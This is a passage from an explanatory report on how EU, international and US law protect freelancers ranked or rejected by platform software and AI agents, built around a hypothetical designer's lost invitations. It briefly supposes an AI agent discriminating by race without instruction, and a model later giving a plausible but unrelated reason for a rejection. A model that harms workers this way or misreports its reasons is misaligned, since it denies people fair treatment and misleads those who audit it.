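Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The act exempts some systems that perform narrow tasks, but not those that profile people, so software that ranks freelancers would probably count as high-risk. Draft guidelines from May 2026 discuss both employment systems and AI agents, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Once the act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies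 will have to keep logs and arrange human oversight, and people will be able to ask what role the AI played in a decision that significantly affected them.

### The new international convention

In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor rights, adopted its first convention on platform work. By early November, no country had ratified it, according to Wang. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and usually takes effect a year after the second ratification, so this one probably won't bind any country before late 2027.

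Simet and Bacciarelli's *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (2026), written just before the final talks, reports that some governments wanted to define workers narrowly, defer to national law and promise transparency without giving workers the power to challenge decisions. The convention could eventually matter most to freelancers in places such as Nairobi and Manila, whom the EU directive doesn't protect, but only if their governments ratify it and enforce it against foreign platforms.

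### Why American law protects freelancers less

The main American laws against job discrimination cover race, sex, religion, national origin, age and disability, but they protect only employees and people applying to become employees. Courts decide who is an employee mainly by how much control the hiring party has over the work. A designer who chooses their own hours, uses their own computer and serves many clients is almost always an independent contractor. If the groomer rejects that designer because she is a woman, the federal ban on sex discrimination in employment probably doesn't apply.

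Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, does protect contractors. It gives everyone the same right to "make and enforce contracts" regardless of race, which includes ancestry and ethnic background. A worker who wins can receive compensation and sometimes punitive damages. The law doesn't cover sex, age or disability. It also protects only people within the jurisdiction of the United States, so a designer in Nairobi probably couldn't use it against an American client.

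A Section 1981 claim also requires proof of intentional discrimination. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff must show they would have had the opportunity if not for their race. A groomer who tells an agent to skip Black designers clearly acts intentionally. If an agent shortlists fewer Black designers and nobody asked it to or knew, the worker has a much harder case, because disparate impact alone isn't enough.

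Section 1981 gives workers no right to an explanation either. A worker can demand a company's records in a lawsuit, but usually only after showing a judge enough facts to make discrimination plausible. Someone in Pia's position would have little to show except fewer invitations.

### Software that screens applicants

The best-known case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software. Workday argued that it only supplied tools and that the employers made the decisions.

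In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Lin reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

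The case could make it easier to hold Upwork or an AI developer responsible for what an agent does, but its direct value to freelancers is limited because the surviving claims rely on laws that protect people seeking employment. A freelancer would need a court to apply the same reasoning under Section 1981, and the lack of intent would still be a problem.

Several state and city rules go further than federal law, but most of those about AI also concern employment.

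| Rule | Start date | What it does | Does it help freelancers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Human Rights Law, as amended | January 2020 | Extends protection from job discrimination to freelancers | Yes |
| New York City law on automated hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 | Requires bias audits and notice to candidates | Probably not |
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Apply discrimination law to automated hiring and require employers to keep records for four years | Mostly not |
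| Illinois law on AI in employment | January 2026 | Bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and requires notice | Mostly not |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | January 2027 | Require notice and, on request, information about how the software made a decision | Yes, if software replaces the human decision |

The last rule mentions "independent contracting opportunities", so it comes closest to the EU's approach. But a platform could argue that Uma only suggests workers and that the client makes the decision. That argument is weak for the designers the client never sees, since no human considers them.

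### The records that would explain the drop

A right to an explanation is useful only if the platform has kept the information needed to provide one. Wang suggests that platforms record changes in workers' eligibility and ranking by date and job category, along with how much work was available. The table shows how such records could distinguish three explanations for Pia's drop from 12 invitations to 3.

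| | First month | Third month if demand fell | Third month if Pia's ranking fell | Third month if clients' choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable jobs posted | 400 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Jobs for which clients saw Pia | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Invitations | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The causes would probably overlap. Suppose the number of suitable jobs falls from 400 to 300, the share of those jobs for which clients see Pia falls from 15 percent to 5 percent, and a fifth of the clients who see her still invite her. Her invitations would fall from 12 to three. Lower demand alone would have reduced them to nine, and her lower visibility accounts for the rest of the fall.

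The records also need to include Pia's rank on each list. If she fell from second to ninth, fewer clients might invite her even though she still appeared in their results. Without her rank, an auditor could mistake the drop in invitations for a change in clients' tastes.

To find out why Pia's ranking fell, an auditor could rerun old searches. If her old profile ranks low under the new software, the software update is probably responsible. If her new profile ranks low under the old software, the cause is more likely a change in her rating, price or availability. The platform would need to keep dated copies of each version of the software and of the profiles of Pia and the other candidates in each search.

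When an AI agent screens workers, the platform should save the model version, the instructions, the profiles in the order the model read them, and the people the model removed at each stage. The platform can't rely on asking the model months later why it rejected Pia, because the model could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice.

Testing for discrimination requires information about race, sex or age, which can be hard to get. Article 7 of the directive forbids platforms from using automated systems to infer workers' race, health or sexual orientation. This protects workers from profiling, but it may make it harder for a platform to carry out the equal treatment check that Article 10 requires. Workers could volunteer the information to an independent auditor instead.

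The directive lets courts order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information, but only if the platform has it. Pia might not notice a problem for three months, and might then take another six to find a lawyer. If the platform deleted its search records after 30 days, she would have little evidence. National laws could prevent this by requiring platforms to keep these records for a minimum period.

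### Does disclosure help workers cheat?

Platforms argue that if they reveal how their rankings work, workers will game them. The 2019 regulation partly accommodates this concern by letting platforms withhold their algorithms and details that would, with reasonable certainty, let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

The argument against disclosure is strongest for ranking factors that are easy to fake. If a platform announced that replying within five minutes raised a worker's rank, workers would buy software that replied instantly, and the platform could no longer use reply times to tell who was attentive. Language models make this worse, because a worker's agent could rewrite a profile within seconds to match whatever a screening model was known to score highly.

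The concern that workers will game the ranking is much weaker for factors that clients care about. If Pia learns that late delivery hurts her ranking, the easiest way to improve it is to deliver on time. Platforms already publish some of their ranking factors. Upwork tells freelancers that their Job Success Score affects their search ranking, and TaskRabbit lists availability, location, pricing and "business factors", according to Wang. The term "business factors" is too vague for workers to game or learn from.

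Secrecy also doesn't stop everyone from gaming the system. An agency with 50 profiles can change one detail at a time and see what happens, which is too risky for a freelancer with only one.

Platforms can limit the risk by giving different people different levels of detail. The public could see the main factors, Pia could see what changed in her own case, and regulators and auditors could examine the full system in confidence. Pia doesn't need the ranking formula to learn that the platform mistakenly recorded one of her deliveries as late. Many workers could pool their explanations to work out the formula, but that would take effort, and it doesn't justify refusing to correct individual errors.

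### When the client's own agent rejects the worker

Responsibility is clearest when the platform runs the agent. Upwork, for example, is responsible for the decisions of its agent, Uma, wherever the directive applies. Buying the software elsewhere wouldn't change this, because the duties also cover systems that another company runs on the platform's behalf.

A client's own agent doesn't act on the platform's behalf. Suppose the groomer connects Claude to Upwork, and Claude reads 30 profiles and rejects Pia's. Upwork can tell Pia that she appeared in the search and that the client invited someone else. It may not know why Claude rejected her, and Article 11 gives her no right to an explanation from the groomer or Anthropic.

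In most cases, the groomer is legally responsible for the hiring decision. Using software is no defense if the groomer told it to exclude people because of their race. If the groomer's business is in the EU, it also has duties under data protection law, and from December 2027 it could have duties under the AI Act as the user of a high-risk system. It may also take on some of a developer's duties if it uses a general-purpose assistant for high-risk hiring. A small business is unlikely to know this. A family that uses an assistant to hire someone for a chore at home would generally be exempt from both laws.

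The assistant's developer has far more influence over how it treats workers, but a worker usually has no contract with the developer and may not know which model was used to reject them. The reasoning in *Mobley* could be used to hold a developer responsible, at least when a client lets the assistant decide whom to reject. It fits less well when the developer supplies a general assistant and the client writes the instructions.

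Assessing Pia's three months would require records from both sides. Upwork knows which profiles it sent to outside agents, while the clients and developers may know what the agents did with them. Upwork controls the server these agents connect through, so it could require them to identify the model, state whether a person reviewed the choice, and give a short reason for each rejection. The reasons might be unreliable, but the other details would at least tell Pia whom to ask.
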